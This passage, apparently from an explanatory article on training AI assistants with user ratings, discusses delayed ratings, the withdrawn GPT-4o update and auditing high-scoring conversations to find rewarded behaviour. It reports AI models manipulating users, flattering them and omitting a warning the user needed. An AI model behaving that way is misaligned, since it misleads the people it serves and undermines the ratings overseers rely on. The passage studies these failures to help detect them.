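Delayed ratings would give people time to find out whether advice worked. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, but did not explain how it would measure it. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a service, can be much harder to predict from individual replies. Delayed ratings can also be out of date. If a company updates its model every five hours, a rating that arrives after 30 days applies to a version about 144 updates old. Such ratings may be more useful for deciding whether to keep a change than for training.

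Auditing the highest-scoring conversations shows more directly what a reward encourages. Suppose a model manipulates users in 2% of conversations, all of which score in the top tenth. A reader who checks 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of finding no manipulation. In the top tenth, one conversation in five would be manipulative, so a random sample of 50 would almost certainly include several.

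The reader still has to recognise the problem. Meta's researchers found the needless goodbyes partly by reading examples, but flattery or a missing fact is harder to spot. In the 2024 experiments, a language model detected openly harmful replies well but often missed subtle ones. An auditor of Karin's conversation would have to read the emails she pasted and notice that the assistant never mentioned Paul's warning.
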